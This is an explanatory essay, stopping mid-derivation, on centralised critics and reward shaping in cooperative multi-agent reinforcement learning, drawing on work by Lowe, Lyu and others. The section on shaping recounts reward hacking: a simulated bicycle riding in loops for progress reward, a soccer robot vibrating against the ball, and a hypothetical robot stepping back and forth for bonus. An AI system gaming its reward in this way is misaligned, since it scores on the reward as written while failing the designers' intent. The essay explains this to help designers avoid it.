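# Centralised critics and reward shaping as a route to safer and more predictable multi-agent behaviour

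## Teams of learning agents, and what safe and predictable mean for them

In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn by trial and error to earn a common reward. Each agent is a program that might control a robot or a traffic light. Researchers study this approach for drone swarms, traffic networks and automated warehouses. Two training aids are common. A centralised critic estimates how well the team is doing from information that the agents will lack once deployed, and reward shaping adds reward during training to guide the agents. Many researchers credit these aids with steadier learning and better teamwork, and they might also make teams safer and more predictable.

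*Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu and colleagues, 2017) describes a task in which simulated robots on a flat plane spread out over a set of landmarks. With three robots and three landmarks, each robot receives an observation at each time step, here the relative positions of the landmarks and the other robots, and chooses an action, such as a push to the left. A robot's policy is the rule that turns its observations into actions. All three robots then receive the same reward, which is higher the closer each landmark's nearest robot is to it and lower when robots collide. No robot is assigned a landmark, so the robots have to learn during training which landmark each should cover.

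The agents learn to maximise long-run reward, measured as the discounted return, $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Lowe and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.95, so a reward twenty steps away counts for about 36% as much as an immediate one. A value function gives the expected return for a situation, or for a situation and an action, if the agents keep to their current policies.

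Actor-critic learning trains a policy (the actor) alongside an estimate of the value function (the critic). Suppose the critic estimates the expected return from the robots' present positions at −12. One robot veers left towards an uncovered landmark, and the reward for that step plus the discounted estimate for the new positions comes to −10, which is 2 better than expected. The algorithm therefore makes the robot's policy more likely to veer left in that situation and shifts the critic's estimate towards −10. A training run consists of thousands of such corrections. The critic does not choose actions, so the robots do not need it after training.

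### The formal setting

Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, sets out the usual model of a cooperative team, the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. It is a tuple

$$(I, S, \{A_i\}, \{\Omega_i\}, P, Z, R, H, \gamma).$$

Here $I$ is the set of agents, $S$ is the set of true states of the world, and $A_i$ and $\Omega_i$ are the sets of actions and observations available to agent $i$. $P$ gives the probability of each next state given the current state and all agents' actions, $Z$ gives the probability of each combination of observations, and $H$ is the number of steps. The reward function $R(s, \mathbf{a})$ depends on the state and the joint action. All agents share this one reward function, which makes the problem cooperative. A solution is a joint policy, made up of one local policy per agent, that maximises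 the expected discounted return.

Each local policy works from that agent's history of observations and actions, because no agent observes the state directly. This history lets a robot that has lost sight of a partner remember where the partner was heading. Amato points out that policies using only the latest observation can be arbitrarily worse than policies with memory.

A stochastic game, or Markov game, has the same structure except that each agent $i$ has its own reward function $R_i$. The agents may then be rivals, teammates or something in between. The distinction matters even to designers who care about a single team score, because a training aid that gives each robot a different bonus turns a Dec-POMDP into a stochastic game during training.

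When agents' rewards can differ, "the best joint policy" may have no clear meaning, so theorists use the Nash equilibrium instead, a set of policies from which no single agent gains by changing its own. Teams with one shared reward also have Nash equilibria, but these may not be the best joint policy. Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2024), in *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use the Climb Game, a classic test in which two agents each make one choice and both receive the payoff shown.

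| | Agent 1 plays A | Agent 1 plays B | Agent 1 plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 2 plays A | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Agent 2 plays B | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| Agent 2 plays C | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Both playing A is a Nash equilibrium and the best outcome. Both playing B gives only 7, but it is also an equilibrium, because an agent that switched to A alone would bring the payoff down to −30. The landmark task also has several equilibria, but they are less harmful. Three robots can be paired with three landmarks in six ways, and once each landmark has its robot, no robot can improve the team's reward by leaving. The pairing a team ends up with depends on chance events during training.

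### Why learning together is hard

Even with a complete description of the task, finding the best joint policy for a team requires a much larger search than finding the best policy for one agent. Amato counts $5^{8}$, or about 390,000, deterministic policies for an agent with five actions, two possible observations and three time steps. Three such agents have roughly $6 \times 10^{16}$ joint policies. In the worst case, solving a finite Dec-POMDP exactly takes time that is essentially doubly exponential in the size of the problem, so learning algorithms instead improve policies gradually from samples.

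Gradual improvement is harder when an agent's partners are also learning. Suppose the first robot has learned to head for the left landmark because the second usually goes right. If the second robot's policy then changes, the first robot's experience no longer reflects how its partner behaves. This problem is called non-stationarity. From one agent's point of view, the rules of the world drift during training, for reasons its own observations may not reveal. This undermines the convergence guarantees of standard algorithms and makes experience replay, the practice of learning again from stored past steps, unreliable.

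Sparse rewards make matters worse. Lowe and colleagues analyse a game in which $N$ agents each choose 0 or 1 at random and the team scores only if all of them choose 1. A single trial moves the policies in the right direction with probability $0.5^N$, which is one in eight for three agents and about one in a thousand for ten. The agents learn nothing from the other trials because the reward is zero.

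When a reward does arrive, it goes to the whole team. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which agent's action, at which time, caused it. In another of Lowe and colleagues' tasks, a speaker names the colour of a landmark and a listener has to go there. If the speaker names the right colour but the listener goes elsewhere, both score badly, and the speaker becomes less likely to send the correct message next time. The delay between message and outcome makes credit assignment harder. Older policy-gradient methods could learn a version in which the listener only had to reconstruct the speaker's observation in a single step, but they failed when the listener had to travel to the landmark.

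### Training with more information than the agents will have

The common response is centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE), in which the training algorithm may use shared information, including the true state and every agent's actions, but the deployed policies use only local observations. Amato says nobody has formally defined the term, and he applies it to any learning that uses information unavailable at execution. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes CTDE as the dominant approach to cooperative learning and as a design principle that many different algorithms follow.

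A centralised critic is one way to apply the principle. During training, it estimates value from all agents' observations and actions, or from the full state, and engineers discard it at deployment. A decentralised critic uses only one agent's own history. In the landmark task, a centralised critic could lower its value estimate for both robots when they converge on the same landmark from opposite sides, regardless of what each robot's own sensors show.

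Shaping changes the reward but not the critic's inputs. Designers write the environment reward to express the task, then add a shaping reward to guide learning, such as a small bonus for each step towards an uncovered landmark. The agents optimise the sum of the two, called the shaped reward. Designers often derive the bonus from a potential function, which assigns each state (or state and joint action) a number for how promising the designers think it is.

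### Four properties and how to measure them

The words "coordinated", "stable", "robust" and "safe" cover at least four separate properties, and a team of learning agents can have some of them without the others. Writers on such teams often use the words interchangeably.

Coordination is how well the agents do the task together. It is measured by the team return or by a task-specific success rate, such as the share of landmarks covered. The return can mislead when the reward includes a penalty for accidents, as in the landmark task, because a team that covers the landmarks faster but collides more can get the same total as a slower team that collides less. Lowe and colleagues therefore also reported distances and collisions separately.

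Reliability concerns how much performance varies between training runs that differ only in their random seed, between partners, and between conditions such as starting positions. An average over episodes can hide this variation. For the speaker and listener, Lowe and colleagues separately reported the share of episodes that ended at the right landmark, 84.0% for their method, and the share of training runs that learned the correct behaviour. The two differ because a competent listener sometimes hovers just outside the target, while a listener that has only learned to go to the middle sometimes reaches the target by chance. Changing partners is a harsher test, because two robots from separate runs may each have learned a workable way to assign robots to landmarks and still head for the same landmark when put together.

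Predictability is how well an observer or a partner can forecast what an agent will do next. Jarne Ornia, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues (2023), in *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization*, measure it by the entropy rate, the average uncertainty per step about an agent's next state given its path so far:

$$\bar h^{\pi} = \lim_{T \to \infty} \frac{1}{T}\, h^{\pi}(X_0, X_1, \dots, X_T),$$

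where $h^{\pi}$ is Shannon entropy and $X_t$ the state at time $t$ under policy $\pi$. An agent that repeats one fixed path has an entropy rate of zero. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives agents no incentive to keep this number low, they argue, and many algorithms push it up by rewarding random actions for the sake of exploration. Their own method subtracts a multiple of the entropy rate from the return, so predictability comes at a possible cost in reward. *Entropy Maximization for Markov Decision Processes Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (2018) takes the observer's side and counts the yes-or-no checks needed on average to follow an agent along its path. The count falls as the task leaves the agent fewer routes.

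Teams can apparently succeed even when agents predict their partners poorly. In one experiment, Lowe and colleagues had each agent build a model of its partners' policies from their observed actions. The speaker's model of the listener remained fairly far from the listener's true policy in KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. But the pair succeeded as often as pairs trained with the true policies.

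Safety, in the narrow sense that experiments can test, is measured by how often a team violates stated limits, such as a minimum clearance. *Safe Continuous-time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form* (2026) counts an episode as a violation if it ever incurs a constraint penalty. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson, 2026) uses the same landmark task, with three to ten agents, but counts overlapping pairs of agents per time step. Both measures ignore how hard agents collide, and they can give very different results. A team whose members brush against each other once in every episode would have a violation rate of 100% by the first measure and near zero by the second.

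Predictable behaviour is not necessarily safe. A robot that cuts across its partner's path at the same spot every time is fully predictable (its entropy rate is zero), but it could still cause a collision.

### A team that coordinates and is not safe

*SafeDiSTL* (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) simulated three agents that jointly push a package past a circular obstacle to a goal. One method tested was MAPPO, a widely used algorithm that trains decentralised policies with a centralised critic, here on the task reward alone. Over six training runs with 500 test episodes each, the package reached the goal in 75.7% of episodes, stayed clear of the obstacle throughout in 10.4%, and did both in 8.8%. Goal success varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 13.7 percentage points. The agents learned the coordination needed to move a shared load, but the centralised critic did not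 reliably keep the load off the obstacle when the reward did not penalise contact.

A team can also be safe but fail at its task. *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (2026) added a safety controller to simple goal-seeking, which kept the safe rate above 96% in all six test environments, but without learned coordination the agents often got stuck. Safety and task performance do not always conflict, however. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues found that when collisions carried almost no weight, coverage of the landmarks fell along with safety, because several agents chased the same landmark and got in each other's way.

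### The claim and the reasons for it

The claim examined here is that better-informed training signals make teams safer or more predictable. Published claims tend to be more modest. The survey *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2025) credits centralised critics with stabilising learning and improving credit assignment. Lyu and colleagues collect earlier claims that these critics improve performance, reduce variance, stabilise training and make policies more robust, but consider most of these gains questionable.

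Lowe and colleagues gave the two reasons that underlie most of this optimism. One answers non-stationarity. Given the state and the actions of all agents, the probability of the next state no longer depends on the policies that produced those actions:

$$P(s' \mid s, a_1, \dots, a_N, \pi_1, \dots, \pi_N) = P(s' \mid s, a_1, \dots, a_N).$$

For a critic that receives every action, the rules of the environment therefore stay fixed while the policies change. The other reason to supply every action is to reduce noise. If a critic receives only one robot's action, the choices of the other two appear random, and that randomness affects every policy update. Supplying their actions should remove it, but Lyu and colleagues reach a different conclusion after analysing the bias and variance of the resulting updates.

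Some early evidence suggests that centralised critics can improve safety. With three robots on the landmark task, Lowe and colleagues' centralised critics averaged 0.209 collisions per episode, compared with 0.375 for independent learners, while the average distance to the landmarks barely changed. With six robots the difference was smaller, at 1.366 collisions compared with 1.585. These averages rest on three training runs per method. The reward in this task already penalised collisions, so the result is consistent with the critic helping the robots to optimise the reward. Neither of the two reasons concerns limits on behaviour or an observer's ability to forecast it. Any safety benefit has to come through the reward, and a team that optimises a badly written reward more effectively may become better at reward hacking, which means scoring well on the reward as written while failing to do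 what the designers wanted.

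## What a centralised critic changes in training, and what it does not

Engineers discard a centralised critic before deployment, so it can affect a team's behaviour only through training updates. Examining a single update shows where the critic's extra information enters and how much of it reaches each agent.

### One training update

Suppose the three robots in the landmark task have just taken a step in a simulator. The training program records each robot's history $h_i$ and action $a_i$, the shared reward $r$ and often the true state. It passes the joint history $\mathbf{h} = (h_1, h_2, h_3)$ to the critic, which returns a value estimate $\hat V(\mathbf{h})$. It does the same for the joint history $\mathbf{h}'$ after the step, and then calculates the advantage,

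$$\hat A = r + \gamma \hat V(\mathbf{h}') - \hat V(\mathbf{h}),$$

which measures how much better the step turned out than the first estimate implied.

The program then updates the actors. For robot $i$, whose policy $\pi_i$ has parameters $\theta_i$, the change is proportional to

$$\hat A \, \nabla_{\theta_i} \log \pi_i(a_i; h_i).$$

The gradient gives the direction in which to change the parameters to make action $a_i$ more likely after history $h_i$. The advantage scales this change, and a negative advantage reverses it. All three robots use the same advantage, but each robot's gradient depends only on its own history and action.

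Everything the critic computes from the other robots' data reaches a robot's policy as a single number. Suppose a wall prevents a robot from seeing whether a partner is heading for the same landmark. The critic may return −8 in one case and −15 in the other, but the robot's history is identical in both, so its policy must assign the same probabilities to its actions. Training can only find the action that does best on average over the two cases.

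Finally, the program moves $\hat V(\mathbf{h})$ towards $r + \gamma \hat V(\mathbf{h}')$ and starts again.

### MADDPG and MAPPO

Lowe and colleagues helped popularise this design in 2017 with MADDPG (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient). It trains a separate centralised critic for each agent, so it also works when the agents' rewards differ. Each actor chooses one definite action, such as a push of a certain strength, and training shifts that choice in whichever direction raises the critic's estimate. COMA, a method from the same period, used one critic based on the true state, with a counterfactual baseline for credit assignment. Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2022) say in *A Deeper Understanding of State-Based Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that the impressive results of these two methods led many later designers to adopt state-based critics without further study.

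Yu and colleagues followed in 2021 with MAPPO, which extends proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a single-agent algorithm, to teams. PPO limits how far a policy can move in one round of training. It takes the ratio $\rho$ of an action's new probability to its old one and maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho \hat A,\; \operatorname{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, \hat A\big),$$

where the clip function holds $\rho$ between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. Once a good action has become more likely by a factor of $1+\epsilon$, raising its probability further brings no gain. MAPPO calculates the advantage with a centralised critic. Its counterpart, independent PPO or IPPO, gives each agent a decentralised critic and otherwise works in much the same way, which makes the pair a convenient test of what centralisation adds. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* attributes part of MAPPO's strength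 to implementation details, and these have nothing to do with who sees what.

In *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lyu, Xiao and colleagues (2021) reduce the claims made for centralised critics to two: they foster cooperation, and they make training faster or more stable. At the time, the developers of the leading methods had not compared them with versions that used decentralised critics.

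Even for a critic that receives every agent's action, the correct estimate of the return changes whenever an agent's policy does. Any critic, centralised or not, is therefore out of date until it has learned from new data. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) goes too far in stating that centralised training "resolves non-stationarity during training".

### Why both critics give the same update on average

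Lyu and colleagues tested the claim about cooperation mathematically, on the assumption that each critic gives exactly the right expected return for the current policies. Let $Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a})$ be the value that a centralised critic assigns to all agents' histories and actions, and $Q_i(h_i, a_i)$ the value that a decentralised critic assigns to agent $i$'s alone. Both are predictions of the same team return. The decentralised value is therefore the centralised value averaged over everything that agent $i$ cannot observe:

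$$Q_i(h_i, a_i) = \mathbb{E}\big[Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) \mid h_i, a_i\big].$$

Now put the centralised value into agent $i$'s update. The gradient term depends only on $h_i$ and $a_i$, so it stays constant while the other agents' data vary, and the average can be taken inside:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) \nabla_{\theta_i} \log \pi_i(a_i; h_i)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[Q_i(h_i, a_i) \nabla_{\theta_i} \log \pi_i(a_i; h_i)\big].$$

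Centralised and decentralised critics give the same expected policy gradient (Theorem 1 in the paper). A decentralised critic averages over the partners while it learns its values, whereas with a centralised critic the averaging happens later, over many policy updates.

Lyu and colleagues find this partly reassuring, because it means a centralised critic will not push agents towards joint behaviour that only a central controller could carry out. But it also means that, in theory, the critic does not help agents coordinate or make them avoid collisions that the reward ignores.

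### The Climb Game

The Climb Game illustrates the theorem. The agents receive 11 if both choose A, but −30 if one chooses A and the other chooses B. If both agents start by choosing at random, each action's value is the average of its three possible payoffs.

| Action | Average payoff for agent 1's choice | Average payoff for agent 2's choice |
|---|---|---|
| A | (11 − 30 + 0) / 3 = −6.33 | (11 − 30 + 0) / 3 = −6.33 |
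| B | (−30 + 7 + 0) / 3 = −7.67 | (−30 + 7 + 6) / 3 = −5.67 |
| C | (0 + 6 + 5) / 3 = 3.67 | (0 + 0 + 5) / 3 = 1.67 |

C has the highest average payoff for both agents. A decentralised critic learns these averages, while a centralised critic learns all nine payoffs, including the 11 for A with A. But when agent 1 plays A, the update uses 11, −30 or 0, depending on its partner's random choice. Over many updates these average −6.33, the same value a decentralised critic learns for A, so agent 1's policy moves towards C with either critic.

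The best action becomes attractive only if the partner already plays it most of the time. Suppose agent 2 plays A with probability $p$ and splits the rest evenly between B and C. Agent 1's expected payoffs are then

$$Q_1(A) = 11p - 15(1-p) = 26p - 15, \qquad Q_1(C) = 5.5(1-p),$$

so A overtakes C when $p$ passes 20.5/31.5, or about 65%. The threshold for agent 2 is about 61%, because C pays slightly less on its side of the table. Under random play $p$ is only 33%, and as each agent moves towards C, it makes A even less attractive to the other. Most of the damage comes from the 30-point loss. If the partner never played B, A would overtake C at 31%. But A scores about as badly as B under random play, so the agents abandon both together.

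Researchers call this kind of trap a shadowed equilibrium. Agents stay at a poor joint outcome because the better action scores badly unless their partners choose it too. Lyu and colleagues trained each method 50 times, and teams with either kind of critic converged on C with C, for a payoff of 5. A single controller that chose both actions always found A with A, because it could make the pair of actions more likely as a unit, whereas separate actors could only make A more likely against whatever the partner happened to do.

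(Strictly speaking, C with C is not a Nash equilibrium in this table, since agent 2 could switch to B and raise the payoff to 6. The agents presumably stay there because by then they hardly ever try B.)

### Why the updates can be noisier

The other claim was that centralised critics make learning more stable. Giving the critic the partners' actions does remove noise from its learning, as Lowe and colleagues argued, but Lyu and colleagues show that the noise reappears in the policy updates.

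Lyu and colleagues use the Morning Game to show how a centralised critic can make policy updates more variable. Two agents make breakfast: agent 1 chooses cereal or pickles, and agent 2 chooses milk or vodka. Cereal with milk earns 3, pickles with vodka earns 1, and the other combinations earn nothing. If agent 2 chooses at random, an accurate decentralised critic always values cereal at 1.5, while an accurate centralised critic values it at 3 when agent 2 picks milk and 0 when it picks vodka. Agent 1 learns to prefer cereal with either critic, but its updates vary more with the centralised one. In 200 trials per method, Lyu and colleagues measured zero variance in the policy gradient per rollout with the decentralised critic and a positive variance with the centralised one.

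Theorem 2 in the later paper generalises the example. Writing $\hat g_{\text{central}}$ and $\hat g_{\text{own}}$ for agent $i$'s single-sample updates with each critic,

$$\operatorname{Var}[\hat g_{\text{central}}] - \operatorname{Var}[\hat g_{\text{own}}] \;\propto\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\operatorname{Var}\big(Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) \mid h_i, a_i\big)\, \big\|\nabla_{\theta_i} \log \pi_i(a_i; h_i)\big\|^2\Big] \ge 0.$$

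The inner variance measures how much the centralised value changes with the partners' histories and actions while agent $i$'s own stay the same. It cannot be negative, so the centralised critic's updates are at least as noisy as a decentralised critic's. The difference disappears when agent $i$'s history exactly predicts what its partners have seen and will do. A centralised critic therefore adds the most noise when teammates find it hard to predict each other.

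Partners' observations can add noise to a centralised critic's values even when their actions do not. In the Guess Game, each of two agents receives a random yes-or-no observation and chooses between two actions. The team scores 10 if both actions match the other agent's observation, −10 if neither does and 0 otherwise. Each agent can only guess what the other observed, so a decentralised critic correctly gives every action a value of 0. A centralised critic receives both observations, so its values are 10, −10 or 0, with a variance of 50, but this doesn't help the agents to guess. In 40 runs per method, Lyu and colleagues found that the centralised critic could not steer the agents towards the best outcome.

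*Multi-Agent Cross-Entropy Method with Monotonic Nonlinear Critic Decomposition* (2025) describes a related problem, centralised-decentralised mismatch. If one agent behaves badly, the centralised values for its partners fall even when they have acted sensibly, and their learning suffers. An earlier remedy splits the centralised critic into a weighted sum of individual critics. This isolates each agent from the others' mistakes, but the split can assign value to the wrong agent. The 2025 method uses a nonlinear split instead. It also changes how the actors learn by extending the cross-entropy method, which samples many candidates and learns from the best of them. In the Climb Game, ordinary policy gradients average the payoff of 11 with the −30, whereas an update that kept only the best joint actions would favour A for both agents, because 11 is the highest payoff in the table.

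### Critics that receive the true state

Many implementations give the critic the true state of the world instead of the agents' histories. A state is usually more compact than a history, and its value is easier to learn. But the deployed policies have to work from histories, and a state leaves out what the agents have found out so far.

Lyu and colleagues show why this matters with Dec-Tiger, a standard test problem in which two agents face two doors, one of which hides a tiger. At each step, an agent can listen or open a door. When both listen, the team loses 2 points, and each agent has an 85% chance of hearing the tiger on the correct side. Opening a door ends the episode. The team scores 20 if both agents open the safe door, −50 if both open the tiger's door and −100 if they open different doors.

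If a team's agents listen twice and then each open the door that seems safer, the state value of listening is −18.175, whichever side the tiger is on. Once both agents have heard the tiger on the left twice, they can be 99.9% sure where it is, and opening the right-hand door has an expected reward of 19.93. Any weighted average of the two state values is still −18.175. The state-based critic gives the same value to a well-informed team as to one that has heard nothing, so the agents get no useful signal about when to listen and when to act.

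Lyu and colleagues prove that this bias can carry over into the policy gradient and that it has no upper limit in general. Training is then no longer guaranteed to converge to a local optimum. They correct the bias by giving the critic both the joint history and the state. Averaged over the states that are possible given a history, this combined value equals the correct history value, so the expected gradient is correct. However, the gradient still has more variance. The table summarises the theory for accurate critics.

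| Critic | Input | Expected policy gradient | Variance of the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decentralised | One agent's history and action | Correct | Lowest of the three unbiased critics |
| Joint-history | All agents' histories and actions | Correct | At least as high as decentralised |
| State-based | True state and all actions | Can be wrong under partial observability | At least as high as joint-history when its values are unbiased |
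| History-state | All histories, true state and all actions | Correct | At least as high as joint-history |

The tasks on which Lowe and colleagues tested MADDPG did not expose the bias, because the agents' joint observations revealed essentially the full state and a good policy needed little memory. The same is largely true of the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a popular benchmark of small combat scenarios from a video game. Each unit has a limited sight range, but distant events rarely affect its best move. When Lyu and colleagues tried different critics with COMA on this benchmark, the state-based one did best in most scenarios. Good scores on these benchmarks are weak evidence of how well a method will do on tasks in which agents have to search for information before they act.

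### What happened in training

Lyu and colleagues also trained real critics on a range of tasks, usually with 20 runs per method, and reported most of the results as learning curves. Centralised and decentralised history-based critics performed about equally well on most tasks, as expected from Theorem 1. On the few tasks where they differed, the decentralised critics did better.

In Dec-Tiger, teams trained with the joint-history critic gave up listening and opened an agreed door on the first step. The tiger is equally likely to be behind either door, so this strategy averages −15. That is poor, but slightly better than the −16.2 expected from agents that listen twice and then choose separately, because those agents often open different doors. The trained team is perfectly predictable, but it opens the tiger's door in half of all episodes. Teams with decentralised critics performed better.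 Lyu and colleagues attribute this to steadier policies, which made the two agents more likely to coordinate for long enough to learn from success.

In Cleaner, two agents earn reward for each new square they visit in a maze with two separate paths. They do best by splitting up, but with the joint-history critic both ended up on the longer path. In Capture Target, where agents must catch a moving target simultaneously, the centralised critic fell behind as the grid grew to 12 by 12 and each agent had more possible observations.

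Move Box is closer to the Climb Game. Two agents have to push a heavy box together, either to a nearby target worth 10 or to a distant one worth 100. Teams with decentralised or joint-history critics settled for the nearby target. Only teams with the state-based critic, the one that can be biased, reached the distant target. Lyu and colleagues suggest that bias and variance can occasionally help policies escape a poor outcome. Designers can hardly rely on this, since the theory gives no reason to expect the bias to favour cooperation. In a recycling task that required two robots to handle large items together, no critic led the robots to cooperate.

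The navigation results are the most relevant to safety, because these tasks penalise collisions. In Antipodal and Cross, agents have to reach their own targets and need to coordinate only for the few steps in which they might collide. The tasks have no poor equilibria in which agents could get stuck, yet some runs with the joint-history critic struggled to reach the best solution, while runs with decentralised critics reached it reliably. Lyu and colleagues attribute this to noisy updates, because positions vary continuously and each agent's partners can therefore have a huge range of histories. These results seem to conflict with the lower collision counts that Lowe and colleagues reported for centralised critics, but the tasks and algorithms differ, and the earlier counts come from only three runs per method.

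### When critics are inaccurate

The main objection to the theorems is that real critics are never exactly right, and Lyu and colleagues agree that their assumption is unrealistic. In practice, a critic learns from limited data while the policies keep changing, which is harder for a decentralised critic. In the Morning Game, a centralised critic needs only a few samples to learn that cereal with milk earns 3. A decentralised critic sometimes receives 3 and sometimes 0, and has to estimate an average that shifts whenever agent 2's policy changes. Its updates are biased while its estimate lags behind.

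Choosing a critic is therefore a trade-off between bias and variance. A decentralised critic tends to give steadier updates than a centralised one, but bases them on less accurate values. The experiments with history-state critics suggest that accuracy often matters more. In theory these critics have the noisiest updates of the three unbiased types, but they matched the others on most tasks and usually did better on complicated or heavily partially observable ones. They had a clear lead late in training on a predator-and-prey task. Lyu and colleagues recommend trying history-state critics first on an unfamiliar task, and using decentralised critics where centralised training is impractical, for instance because no simulator exists.

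Newer theory supports giving the critic extra information. *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2025) analyses a learner whose critic receives the state but whose policy has only a limited memory. That memory may represent two different situations in the same way, a problem known as aliasing. The paper bounds the learner's error after a finite amount of training and finds that giving the critic the state removes the error terms caused by aliasing. The result applies to critics that are linear functions of their inputs, so it doesn't directly cover the neural networks most teams use. *Reinformed Dreamer* (2026) notes a second bound, for a different algorithm, that also favours the extra information.

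The variance result depends on how an algorithm uses its critic. Theorem 2 compares updates weighted by exact action values. MAPPO and similar algorithms instead start from sampled rewards, which already contain the randomness of the partners' behaviour, and subtract the critic's estimate as a baseline. If the baseline varies with the partners' histories as the return does, subtracting it removes noise.

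McAlinden, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Centralized Critics for N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork*, worked out when this happens in teams where some members follow fixed policies that the trainer does not control. They compared a critic that received only the controlled agents' histories with one that also received those of the uncontrolled partners. Holding the estimate of the action value fixed, the wider critic reduces variance when

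$$\operatorname{corr}(Q, V) > \frac{\sigma_V}{2\sigma_Q},$$

where the correlation and the standard deviations $\sigma_V$ and $\sigma_Q$ describe how the state of play's value $V$ and the chosen action's value $Q$ vary across the partners' possible histories.

McAlinden and colleagues give the example of a game in which six agents score 1 if they all choose the same number, 0 or 1. Four uncontrolled agents favour either 0 or 1 for a whole episode. When the two controlled agents both choose 0 with probability 80% and both choose 1 otherwise, the wider critic cuts the variance of the advantage for choosing 0 from 0.221 to 0.124. If they choose 0 only 20% of the time, the variance rises to about 0.265. The benefit depends on the current policy, but the researchers conjecture that the reductions in variance usually outweigh the increases because the reductions are greatest for the actions that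 agents choose most often.

In training, the wider critic matched or beat the narrower one on every task tested. In Stag Hunt, where agents incur a penalty for trying to catch a stag without enough help, agents trained with the wider critic under one of the two algorithms scored higher with all four types of unfamiliar partner, significantly so with three. On a StarCraft scenario with eight units against nine, the wider critic significantly improved results with all five types of partner under one algorithm but made no significant difference under the other. Both critics in this study are centralised, so the results show the value of adding partners' histories to a critic that already covers several agents. They do not show that a centralised critic beats a decentralised one.

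Direct comparisons between centralised and independent training have produced mixed results. *CoRe-MARL* (2026) trained agents for 30,000 episodes to redistribute resources across a network of centres. Over the last 100 episodes, MAPPO averaged a reward of −5.68, against −17.81 for IPPO. At the final checkpoint, the worst-served centre received 31.0% better service under MAPPO, but the service gap, a measure of inequality between centres, was only 4.5% smaller. Early in training, MAPPO provided good overall service while the gap was at its widest, and it narrowed the gap only later. *A Gamified Framework for Conflict-Driven Design* (2026) found that MAPPO learned faster than independent learners in a board game and kept its higher returns.

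*On the Fundamental Limitations of Decentralized Learnable Reward Shaping* (2025) reports a substantial advantage for centralised training in cooperative navigation and argues that decentralised coordination has fundamental limits. But the decentralised methods in that study also learned their own shaping rewards, so the difference cannot be attributed to the critic alone. If Theorem 1 holds, a centralised critic's advantage must come from learning values more accurately, since an accurate decentralised critic would give the same updates on average.

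*TABX* (2026) compared MAPPO and IPPO in simulated team battles. Both did well in most scenarios, but IPPO, which has no centralised critic, did better than MAPPO in three. The paper concludes that the benefit of a centralised critic depends on what the agents can observe and what state information the critic receives. Engineers can train with both algorithms to see which works better for their task, since the choice of critic does not change what the deployed agents need to observe.

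## Potential-based advice and the equilibria it preserves

Unlike the choice of critic, a shaping reward changes what the agents optimise. The best-known case of shaping gone wrong comes from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), in which a single program learned to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* (Randløv, 1998; Danish for "How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?") describes the balancing part. The program's only feedback was a penalty when the bicycle fell over. At each step it read the angles of the bicycle and the handlebars and how fast they were changing, then chose how hard to turn the handlebars and whether to lean. On average it fell about 500 times before it could stay upright for 1,000 seconds.

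Finding a distant goal by trial and error is hard because a program that wanders at random almost never reaches it, and so almost never earns the reward. By the usual account, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a program for riding a bicycle closer to the goal but did not penalise it for moving away, and it learned to ride in circles. A loop earns reward under this scheme only if part of it leads closer to the goal. Some accounts have the bicycle circling the goal, but a circle centred exactly on the goal would earn nothing, because the distance would never change. Suppose each metre of progress earns 1 point, and each lap takes the bicycle 30 metres closer and then 30 metres further away. Each lap earns 30 points, so after 34 laps the program has collected more than it would for riding 1,000 metres straight to the goal, and it can keep circling to earn more.

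David Andre and Astro Teller rewarded a simulated soccer robot for touching the ball, and it learned to stand next to the ball and vibrate, touching it as often as possible. A team could exploit a poorly designed bonus in the same way. If each robot in the landmark task earns a small bonus for every step towards an uncovered landmark, it can keep collecting the bonus by stepping back and forth without covering any landmark.

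### A reward that cancels around a loop

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced well-known bugs of this sort to shaping rewards that did not come from a potential function. Their remedy was to give each state $s$ a potential $\Phi(s)$ and to pay the learner for the change in potential at each step, from $s$ to the next state $s'$:

$$F(s, s') = \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

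For potential-based advice in its simplest form, suppose the designers of the landmark task set the potential at 10 points for each covered landmark, with $\gamma = 0.95$. A robot that covers the first landmark receives $0.95 \times 10 - 0 = 9.5$. If it leaves on the next step, it receives $0.95 \times 0 - 10 = -10$. Because that penalty comes one step later, it subtracts only $0.95 \times 10 = 9.5$ from the return. This cancels the initial reward, so the robot gains nothing by stepping on and off the landmark.

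The same cancellation happens along any path. Over an episode of $T$ steps that visits the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$, the shaping rewards add

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \big[\gamma \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big]$$

to the return. Written out, the sum begins

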